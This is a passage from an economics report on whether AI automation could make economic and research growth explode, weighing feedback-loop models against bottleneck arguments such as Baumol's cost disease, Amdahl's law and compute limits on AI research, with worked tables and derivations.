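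The paper sets r_S at about 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and the workers' share of income at 0.6. The estimates of β above imply similar values for r_H (1/0.2, or 5) and r_A (1/3, or about 0.33). If AI automates the same share f of tasks everywhere, the left side of the condition is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53), or 7.53f.

| What AI automates | Left side of the condition | Share needed for growth to accelerate |
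|---|---|---|
| The same share of every field | 7.53f | 13% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | about 1f | about 100% |
| Production of goods and services only | 1f | full automation only reaches the borderline |
| General research only | 0.53f | even full automation is not enough |

Thirteen per cent is far below the full automation that Karnofsky thought necessary. But two thirds of the 7.53 comes from hardware, so the threshold depends heavily on whether chips keep improving as they have. The threshold would rise to 18% if r_H were 3 and to 28% if r_H were 1.

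Whether automating AI research alone would accelerate growth is contested because r_S, the estimate for software, is about 1. At that value, full automation leaves the loop almost exactly on the borderline between speeding up and slowing down, so a small change in the estimate changes whether growth is predicted to accelerate. Automating all production also puts the economy on the borderline. Growth would then be exponential but could still be very fast. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that AI workers could bring growth above 30% a year without new discoveries.

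The condition shows whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. For that, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI takes over all of software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, the equations reach infinity within six years. The 5% makes a large difference. Software contributes about 1 to the left side of the condition, and the other fields add 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from hardware. If AI instead automates 15% of tasks in every field, infinity arrives after 16 years, and if it automates 20%, after nine. (The paper's main text swaps the last two results, but the note to its figure has them in the order that makes sense, since more automation should bring the date forward.)

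In the simulation, automation happens all at once, with no delays for building data centres, persuading firms to adopt AI or getting permission. The simulation also applies the same equations to growth rates far above any that economists have observed.

Most importantly, these results assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, which is why automating 13% of tasks has such a large effect. When σ is 1 and people's work does not change, research input rises in proportion to the AI workforce to the power of f. With f at 0.13, having a thousand times as many AI workers multiplies research input by 2.5, and having a million times as many multiplies it by 6, with no upper limit. If σ were 0.5, research input could never rise by more than 15%, however many AI workers were added, because the other 87% of the work would hold it back. The condition would then fail long before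 infinity unless the automated share kept rising. The paper finds that growth can still explode if automation spreads fast enough.

### Estimates for AI research

Software is so close to the borderline that whether its progress would accelerate depends on the exact value of r. The estimates that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill collected in 2025 are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within given limits), about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Progress would accelerate in three of these fields if AI did all the research, but none of the four closely resembles the development of today's AI systems.

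In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for AI research itself. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% ranges are wide (roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes a loop that slows down. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, built their September 2026 analysis on these estimates.

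Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Recent estimates suggest that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. Li and colleagues calculate that the equations would reach infinity after 19 months, though they use the numbers only as an illustration.

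The value of λ calls for caution because it implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas economists normally expect less than twice as much. A likely reason is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate attributes to researchers progress that came partly from chips. Chan and colleagues point out that this would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips. Scarce computing power for experiments could also slow the loop.

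Other errors could bias estimates of r in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a system to use tools. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to several mediocre ones, although an exceptional researcher may be irreplaceable by any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who published papers, which could bias their estimates either way. Overall, the evidence makes an accelerating software loop plausible but is too weak to show that r exceeds 1.

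*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), also published in September, examines whether the loop is already accelerating now that AI does part of the research. It concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough". This is consistent with an r above 1, because r describes what would happen after AI had taken over all the research.

They follow the loop through three links, from research effort to more efficient algorithms, from those to more capable AI, and from more capable AI back to research effort:

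1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The return to research is therefore about 1, meaning that a tripling of effort eventually triples efficiency.
2. Tripling efficiency raises an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability, by about seven points. This assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power for training.
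3. For the loop to accelerate, those seven points have to at least triple research effort, which works out at roughly 15% for every point.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. To estimate how much AI helps, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, and at this rate tripling efficiency would less than double research effort.

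Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also cite a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which people reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Those gains would mean only 2% to 4% a point. Research as a whole also speeds up by less than an engineer's tasks do, because it needs computing power as well as people.

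The 15% threshold is uncertain too. One estimate listed in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a true fourfold gain would be enough. But inputs may now be growing much faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing faster, each unit of input produces less progress, and the threshold is higher.

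The authors expect the benefit per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out an acceleration soon. They ask AI companies to publish how they split research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, because outsiders can only guess. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report such figures to governments and outside auditors.

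## The reply that output is held back by the tasks done worst

A research feedback loop can speed up growth only while better AI keeps adding to total output. According to the bottlenecks reply, those additions shrink, because AI improves some of the economy's tasks and leaves others much as they were. The reply has three premises:

1. Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and more of one cannot fully make up for too little of another. In other words, σ is below 1.
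2. Some of these essential tasks improve slowly, even while others improve fast.
3. When every task is essential, the slow ones put a ceiling on output.

Therefore, even unlimited speed at the other tasks brings only a finite gain.

The ceiling follows mathematically from σ being below 1, as in the earlier example of the firm that designs and tests products. Someone who rejects the reply has to argue that σ is higher, that the slow tasks will speed up, or that the ceiling is too high to matter.

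Someone can make this reply and still expect AI to matter a great deal. Jones, one of its main defenders, thinks AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of our lifetime. He and his co-authors accept that growth could explode if machines did every task.

### Baumol's cost disease

The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol. In 1967, as Aghion and colleagues recount, he observed that industries with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. This has happened to agriculture, and to manufacturing in many countries. Industries that improve slowly, perhaps including many services, grow as a share.

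Suppose people spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on care for children and the elderly. Factory workers become 10% more productive every year, care workers do not, and people can move freely between the two kinds of job. Goods get cheaper, but if σ is 0.5, people buy only somewhat more of them, so the share of income spent on goods shrinks. The whole economy grows each year by roughly 10% multiplied by that share.

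| Year | Factory productivity | Share of spending on goods | Growth of total output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% a year | 1 |
| 24 | 10 | 24% | 2.4% a year | 2.3 |
| 48 | 100 | 9% | 0.9% a year | 3.3 |
| 72 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.3% a year | 3.8 |

Factories keep improving at the same speed, yet growth almost stops. Care also becomes far more expensive relative to goods, because care employers have to match the wages that factories could pay. Economists call this the cost disease, although everyone in the example gets richer.

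Aghion and colleagues applied Baumol's observation to automation. In their model, the automated part of the economy takes a larger share of spending when machines take over more tasks, and a smaller share when machines become more plentiful and their products cheaper. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Output settles into steady growth, and people end up with a vanishing share of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because their tasks are the scarce ones. They conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

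Jones and Tonetti trace the idea of "weak links" to a 1993 theory by Michael Kremer, the economist who also studied the million-year population record. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold and leaked. The better parts of the shuttle could not make up for a bad seal. A slow task does not destroy an economy the way a bad seal destroyed the shuttle, so the example illustrates what "essential" means but not how much a weak link reduces output.

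### What perfect automation would add

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu complained that many arguments against explosive growth never quantified the limits they described. Jones and Tonetti have since derived a formula for how large the gain would be if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same.

The derivation starts from the CES formula, with the economy's tasks in two groups:

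Y^ρ = a·X₁^ρ + b·X₂^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

X₁ is the amount done of the tasks that AI takes over, X₂ is the amount done of all the others, and a and b are their weights. The cost share, s, is the fraction of total spending that goes to the first group of tasks before AI takes them over.

1. In a competitive market, each group's share of spending equals its share of the right-hand side. So a·X₁^ρ equals s·Y^ρ, and b·X₂^ρ equals (1 − s)·Y^ρ.
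2. AI makes X₁ infinite. Since ρ is negative when σ is below 1, X₁^ρ falls to zero and the first term disappears.
3. Only the second term remains, so the new output satisfies Y_new^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ.
4. Solving for the ratio of new to old output gives

Y_new/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In the firm example, design accounts for half the costs, so s is ½. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives a ceiling of 2, as before.

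Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to three cases. The first is software, which accounts for about 2% of US output. The second is all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of national income, and the paper assumes that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. In the third case, AI does 95% of all tasks infinitely well and people do the remaining 5%. The formula depends on costs, not the number of tasks, so this case assumes that those tasks also account for 95% of costs.

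| What AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% | no limit |
| All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times | no limit |
| 95% of tasks (s = 95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times | no limit |

The paper's preferred value of σ is 0.3. Its text gives the gain from cognitive work as 18%, but the formula gives a factor of 1.19, or 19%.

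Conversable Economist also reports 19%, but describes it as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs. The formula gives 35% for that. The 19% figure is for half of workers' pay, which is a third of the economy.

Jones's simplified versions of the result hold only for some values of σ. In slides he presented in May 2026, he says that an infinite amount of any task raises output by that task's share of the economy, so infinite software would make people 2% richer. That rule holds only when σ is about 0.5 and the share is small. At the paper's own σ of 0.3, infinite software adds less than 1%. He also says that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If each link accounts for a twentieth of costs, the formula makes output 2.3 times as large at σ = 0.3 and 6.7 times as large at σ = 0.5. The effect is modest only when σ is close to zero, as it would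 be for a real chain.

The formula also shows how much automation a large gain would require. At σ = 0.3, output doubles if AI does infinitely well the tasks that account for 80% of costs, and it rises tenfold only when that share reaches 99.5%. This fits the claim in Jones's article that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. It also supports Karnofsky's worry that the last 1% of tasks could matter enormously.

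### A one-time gain

These gains raise the level of output. Once AI does a task infinitely well, that task cannot raise output any further, and from then on output grows only as fast as the remaining tasks improve.

Suppose an economy would normally grow by 2% a year, and AI takes ten years to perfect all cognitive work. At σ = 0.3, growth rises to about 3.8% a year for that decade. If the remaining tasks still improve by 2% a year, growth then returns to 2%. Output stays 19% above its old path, which puts the economy about nine years ahead. In their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti assume a σ of 0.5 and put the gain at 50%, but they still describe it as only a "one-time level effect".

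Growth could even end up slower than before. Jones and Tonetti show that if people always have to do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them. Their examples of tasks that people may keep for several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. For their simulations, they assume that people improve by 0.5% a year. At that rate, output would double only every 140 years.

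However, a one-time gain can still bring very fast growth while it lasts. If AI took over 95% of tasks within five years, the 3.6-fold gain at σ = 0.3 would lift growth to about 32% a year for those five years, which is above the usual threshold for explosive growth. The formula limits how much output can rise in total, but not how quickly. So it only partly answers Erdil and Besiroglu, who wanted to know how much growth could accelerate.

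A series of one-time gains can also add up to lasting growth. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines keep taking over more tasks, removing one bottleneck after another. Growth would stop only if automation stopped and nothing else improved.

### What happens when workers change jobs

The formula assumes that "everything else stays the same", which makes the gains look smaller than they would probably be. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who now do it would be free to do something else, but in the formula they produce nothing.

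In an economy where labour is the only input and people can do any job, workers move to the remaining tasks when AI takes over some of them. If the automated tasks had cost share s, the remaining tasks then have 1/(1 − s) times as many workers as before. Output rises by that factor on top of the original gain, so the exponent changes from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti use the same exponent elsewhere in their paper, where they work out how automation concentrates labour on fewer tasks, but do not apply it to these cases. The figures in the last column below are therefore this report's own calculations, with σ at 0.3.

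| | Workers produce nothing after automation | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when s = 1/3 | 1.19 times | 1.8 times |
| Gain when s = 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| Share needed to double output | 80% | 38% |
| Share needed for ten times the output | 99.5% | 80% |

An 80% gain is about four times as large as a 19% gain. The difference is larger in the 95% case. An economy that grew 72-fold in 16 years would grow by 30% a year, even though people still did 5% of the tasks and σ was far below 1.

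Real economies lie somewhere between the two columns. Production also takes tools and materials, without which an electrician cannot rewire a building. Suppose workers earn two thirds of income, AI takes over half of their work, and the displaced workers double the number of people in the remaining jobs, while the stock of machines stays fixed. By the same kind of arithmetic, output then rises by 48%. Over time, firms would add to this gain by building more machines for the remaining tasks. But a programmer needs training to become an electrician, and some people would stop working instead, which would reduce the gain.

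Jones and Tonetti present the formula as a warm-up exercise, and their full model lets both workers and machines move between tasks. But people often quote the small numbers from the exercise without this context, and those numbers are small partly because the exercise doesn't let workers move to other tasks.

### The evidence that σ is below 1

Every gain in these tables depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.9, perfecting cognitive work would multiply output by 38, even if no worker changed jobs. Output would still have a ceiling, but one too high to be much of a limit. At σ = 1 the reply fails, because doing even one task infinitely well makes output infinite.

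No one has measured σ between all the tasks in an economy. Economists have instead estimated how easily firms replace workers with capital, usually by observing what firms do when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Jones and Tonetti cite three sources:

- A 2022 review of many earlier estimates, by Gechert and colleagues, argues for an average of 0.3.
- Oberfield and Raval (2021) obtain values between 0.5 and 0.7.
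- Young (2025) obtains values of around 0.4 to 0.5.

All of these estimates are well below 1. Jones and Tonetti argue that the σ between tasks must be lower still, because a firm can replace workers with machines in two ways. When wages rise, it can do more of the tasks that machines already do and fewer of those that people do. It can also switch some tasks from people to machines. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, whereas σ includes only the first. This is a good reason to treat the estimates as an upper limit on σ.

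Spending on computers also supports the reply. The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computer use spread. If people could easily substitute computing for other things, its falling price should have led them to spend a larger share of their income on it. But computers were also getting rapidly cheaper in the 1990s, when the share rose. The model can explain that rise if computers were taking over new tasks at the time, so we can't infer σ from the share alone.

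Young found that capital in the United States appears to become less productive over time, and Jones and Tonetti confirm this with a different measure of output. They calculate that its productivity has fallen by 1.0% a year in private business since 1950. Machines have obviously not got worse. Jones and Tonetti's explanation is that automation spreads the available machines over more tasks, which leaves fewer for each one. In their model, this reduces the measured productivity of capital only if σ is below 1. The finding therefore also supports a σ below 1, but other explanations are possible, and it does not show how far below 1 σ is.

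The estimated gain depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March, which lowered the gain from perfect cognitive work from 50% to 19%. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a July 2026 blog post, their value is now 0.2. That would make the gain 11%, less than a quarter of the first estimate, without any change in AI.

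### Whether the evidence applies to AI

The estimates of σ describe how firms have responded to ordinary changes in wages and prices. They can predict what would happen if some tasks became free and unlimited only if σ stays constant, as the CES formula assumes. There are no data from anywhere near that extreme. Given decades to adapt to a nearly free input, firms might find substitutes they never looked for when machines became a few per cent cheaper.

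They might, for example, drop a slow task altogether, as companies did when cheap video calls replaced some business trips. Jones and Tonetti would describe the video call as a new way to do an old task, such as meeting a customer. In that description, σ stays low, but the task turns out to be easier to automate than it looked. The evidence on σ therefore shows only how much tasks would matter if they stayed slow, not which ones will.

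A single σ for the whole economy also hides differences between kinds of work. Better design may substitute well for some of the labour of assembling a product, but better diagnosis may do little to replace nursing. The gain from AI depends on how well cognitive work can substitute for the work that is not automated, and estimates for capital and labour as a whole do not measure this separately.

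Even so, I am more confident that σ is below 1 than I am in any particular value. People need food and other physical goods, and it is hard to imagine an economy in which unlimited thinking made all physical work unnecessary. Aghion and colleagues also consider it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential. Advocates of explosive growth do better to dispute the premise that some tasks stay slow.

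### Slow tasks that no person does

Bayesian Investor argues that σ "ceases to matter once the weak links are no longer human labor". If robots can do every physical task, the economy can build more robots for whichever task is furthest behind. In the full-automation case of Jones and Tonetti, output becomes proportional to the stock of machines, and growth explodes even though σ is still below 1. Labour bottlenecks are severe because people increase in number and improve slowly, but robots in that model do not have these limits.

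But the objection is too broad as stated. An essential input can stay scarce without involving human labour, and σ then matters just as much. Conversable Economist gives land and natural resources as examples. Bayesian Investor also expects weak links after 2030, mostly limits on energy. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, which have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, which have become only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem limits how much of a fuel's heat any engine can turn into useful work, however intelligent its designer.

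Such limits may still be far away. An economy can build more power plants without making each one more efficient, and even if output has a ceiling, it could be twice today's level or a thousand times it. The labour bottlenecks probably matter more for growth in the coming decades, and they last only until machines can do the work.

AI could also raise the ceiling by improving the slow tasks through research. Aghion and colleagues model this possibility by letting progress in physical work depend on the level of machine intelligence. In their equations, if intelligence explodes, productivity at physical tasks and total output explode too, even though σ is below 1. They doubt the equations are right, because physical limits might stop the improvement and discoveries may become too hard to find. A more immediate difficulty is that research is itself made up of tasks, some of which may also be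 slow.

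## Bottlenecks inside research

In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Ramani and Wang give a simple example of how a slow task can hold back research. Suppose innovation takes two interdependent steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI does all the summarising, people still have to do the pipetting before they can write the next paper. They add that in practice, researchers would also have to wait for a review board's approval.

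If summarizing used to take half the time needed to produce a paper, instant summaries double the number of papers, and improving the summaries after that doesn't increase it further. The Gradient quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which the teacher lets nobody leave until everyone has finished. Unless we can automate everything, he writes, "we get no acceleration at all". But the pace doubles in the summaries example, so his claim is true only of sustained acceleration.

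Pipetting is unlikely to stay a bottleneck, because many laboratories already have robots that do it. Automation is less likely to shorten the time it takes for cells to grow or patients to recover.

### Amdahl's law and a ten-year drug programme

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

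Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that improves, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If the original time is 1, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/k. The speed-up is the old total divided by the new one, and it can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large k is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a drug programme spends two years designing the drug and eight on laboratory tests, patient trials and regulatory review. Design takes up a fifth of the ten years, so p is 0.2.

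| What changes | Length of the programme | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Design becomes 10 times faster | 8.2 years | 1.22 times |
| Design becomes instant | 8 years | 1.25 times |
| Everything except design becomes twice as fast | 6 years | 1.67 times |
| Design becomes instant and the rest twice as fast | 4 years | 2.5 times |

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. To achieve the same tenfold speedup on a ten-year programme with two years of design, a company would have to make design instant and also cut the other eight years to one.

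Simulation could replace some laboratory tests. If a computer model accurately predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, chemists need to make and test fewer molecules. But no one can yet reliably simulate a new drug's effects on the human body over several years, and researchers would need results from real trials to check such a simulation. Simulation is therefore likely to shorten laboratory testing well before it shortens trials.

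Doing more things at once shortens some delays. A trial can recruit patients faster at 100 hospitals than at ten, but if it tests whether a drug prevents relapses for five years, doctors still have to follow the patients for five years. Companies can also overlap stages that normally follow one another, as the makers of Covid-19 vaccines did, but they lose more money if the drug fails.

A company could also run ten times as many programmes at once. Each would still take eight years with instant design, but ten times as many would finish each year. Amdahl's law limits how soon a project finishes, but growth also depends on how many finish, so in this respect the 1.25 figure understates what AI could do. This would require ten times as many laboratories and trial patients, though, and the first additional drugs would not arrive for eight years. Running experiments in parallel also helps little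 when each one depends on the result of the last.

Inference Magazine expects the number of experiments a field can carry out to be the most likely limit in chip research, robotics and biomedicine.

### Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same amount of every kind of work. In practice, a better-designed project may need fewer experiments. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the earlier paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, allows for this in a model of research. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the effect of AI depends on:

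- the share of research tasks that AI can do
- how productive AI is at those tasks
- how strong the bottlenecks are, which σ measures here as it does in the wider economy.

In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between tasks to make as much progress as possible. Its machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Let s be the share of the budget spent on machines, and suppose machines become k times more productive at the tasks they already do.

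1. Set the original cost of one unit of progress at 1. When the laboratory divides its budget in the best way, the CES formula implies that this cost, raised to the power 1 − σ, is the sum of a term for machines and a term for people. At the start these terms are s and 1 − s.
2. More productive machines reduce the cost of machine tasks to 1/k of what it was. The machine term falls to s/k^(1−σ), and the term for people stays the same.
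3. The new cost of a unit of progress, P, therefore satisfies P^(1−σ) = (1 − s) + s/k^(1−σ).
4. The same budget now buys 1/P times as much progress, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, with shares of money in place of shares of time. (Jones pairs Amdahl's law with σ = 0.5, which is right if the laboratory cannot move money between tasks.)

Staff account for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, and everything else accounts for about a third. With s at one third and σ at 0.5, infinitely productive machines would make research 2.25 times as fast, while Amdahl's law would give only 1.5. The laboratory gains a factor of 1.5 by moving the money it no longer needs for machines to the slow tasks, and another factor of 1.5 because unlimited machine work substitutes for some of the work people do.

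But no AI can replace a telescope or a laboratory building. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, s falls to one sixth and the maximum speed-up is a factor of 1.44.

Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks from people. The table shows the speed-up when machines are infinitely productive at everything they do. Jones gives the results for σ = 0.5 in the first, second and fourth rows, and the other figures come from the same formula.

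| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 15 times | 48 times | 225 times |
| 99% | 150 times | 1,300 times | 22,500 times |

At σ = 0.5, research cannot become ten times as fast until AI takes over slightly more than half of people's tasks, no matter how capable the AI is. If AI does 60% of those tasks, a tenfold speed-up requires machines about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it does 80%, machines about ten times as productive are enough. Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than extreme ability at a few of them.

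But automating more tasks is not enough by itself. In one of his examples, machines do half of all research tasks for a third of the budget. If they took over every remaining task without becoming more productive, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. If machines were only as cost-effective as people, full automation would add nothing, because the laboratory would get the same work for the same money. The simple argument therefore depends on AI researchers being cheap as well as capable.

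All these multiples describe the initial jump, which fades because of diminishing returns unless AI keeps improving or research budgets keep rising. A jump in one field also has a smaller effect on the whole economy, because slow sectors hold back total output. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck" problem.

Even so, smaller accelerations could make people much richer if they lasted. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year with 2.6%, which is 1.44 times as fast. After 150 years, people would be about 15 times as rich as today at the lower rate and almost 50 times as rich at the higher one.

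### How well can ideas replace experiments?

The best direct evidence on σ in research comes from a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields by Ahmadpoor and Jones (the same Benjamin Jones). They found σ below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the typical one. However, they measured how well research teammates substitute for one another, and AI may combine with people or laboratory equipment differently.

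Benjamin Jones also points to past automation. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He argues that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize, has not by itself made drug design much faster. These examples suggest a low σ but do not prove it. Research may have become harder over the same period, so computers could have helped a great deal even if progress only held steady.

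Researchers can replace some experiments with thought by choosing better which ones to run. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes how AI can rank molecules, materials or designs before anyone pays for expensive tests. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and better selection raises this to one in five, the same number of trials produces twice as many useful drugs. But each trial still takes the same time, and even perfect selection would make the trials only ten times as productive.

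Selection works best where AI has plenty of data. *AI in Science*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, contrasts data-rich biology with physics, where the anomalies that lead to new theories are rare. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that in drug research, AI helps most with moderately novel drugs and in companies that know enough to recognise its false positives. For radically new ideas, AI may have little to learn from until someone runs the experiment.

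### Computing power as the scarce input in AI research

Bottlenecks may be weakest in AI research, because it doesn't require growing cells or following patients. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps, whereas biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback.

Automated research still has parts that improve at different speeds. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system with two necessary processes, each using half the computing. If AI nearly eliminates the computing one of them needs, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new model designs. AI might therefore bring a "growth spurt" that ends when the easier process has little room left to improve.

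Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, quoted in Inference Magazine, guessed that the team would work perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. That suggests chips matter a great deal, but we can't infer from it how much adding researchers would speed up the work if the number of chips stayed the same.

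Automated researchers would also use some of the chips that experiments need. Inference Magazine argues that if an automated researcher's ideas are no better than the best human researcher's, a company should run no copies of it and keep the chips for experiments. This seems too strong, because AI can also write code and find bugs, which makes each experiment more useful. OpenAI has increased the share of its research computing used for internal coding a hundredfold, which suggests that it sees enough benefit to give up some chips.

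Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure how well research labour and computing power replace each other in leading AI companies. Their model adds a fixed amount of computing power for experiments to the software feedback loop. Whether software progress explodes then depends on σ:

| Elasticity between computing power and research labour | Condition for an explosion |
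|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β, the condition from the earlier model of software research |
| σ = 1 | λ × labour's weight in research > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0, meaning that discoveries become easier over time |

If β were negative, progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A σ below 1 would therefore make an explosion through software alone very unlikely.

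To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that would suggest a high σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The first treats research as a combination of labour and raw computing power, and gives 2.58. The second replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

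An invented example shows how the same facts can give such different answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher. In the first version, a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold rise in use, so σ is 2. Now suppose that the largest models also need 100 times as much computing power as before. An experiment at that size costs ten times as much as before, but each researcher still runs the same number, so in the second version σ is 0.

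The choice between the versions therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be for researchers to learn something useful from it. If small experiments are enough, cheaper chips have let each researcher run far more useful experiments, but if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, researchers have gained little.

The data cannot settle this, because they consist of only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most of them. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research computing at a third of its spending on training in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates, but both could be wrong if the true ratio shifted over time. The second version is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio implies that the number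 of large experiments a company could run never changed.

The first result is also less secure. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power another way, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. The second version's estimate stays near or below zero in all their checks. Both researchers later joined Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2026 paper calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive".

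### Learning from smaller experiments

Other evidence partly supports the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help larger models more. Researchers could miss the value of such an innovation if they tested it only on a small model.

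However, companies already use small training runs as simulations to predict how larger ones will turn out. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the computing power needed for one full-size run. A fixed advantage like this does not change their conditions for an explosion, since human researchers already have it. But if AI keeps getting better at learning from small runs, the number of useful experiments can grow without more chips. Chan and colleagues consider such improvements plausible, and say that more data are needed to tell whether computing power would stop an explosion.

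More parallel work cannot solve this problem because, with a fixed number of chips, two experiments that run at the same time get half the computing power each. AI can still save computing power by stopping failing experiments early or designing one run to answer several questions, but this doesn't help when a question requires a full-size training run.

Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling could be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson works through a case in which labour and computing power have equal weight and σ is about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress up to 32 times as fast on the same chips, compared with twice as fast at σ = 0.5.

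## Whether automation can move faster than the bottlenecks

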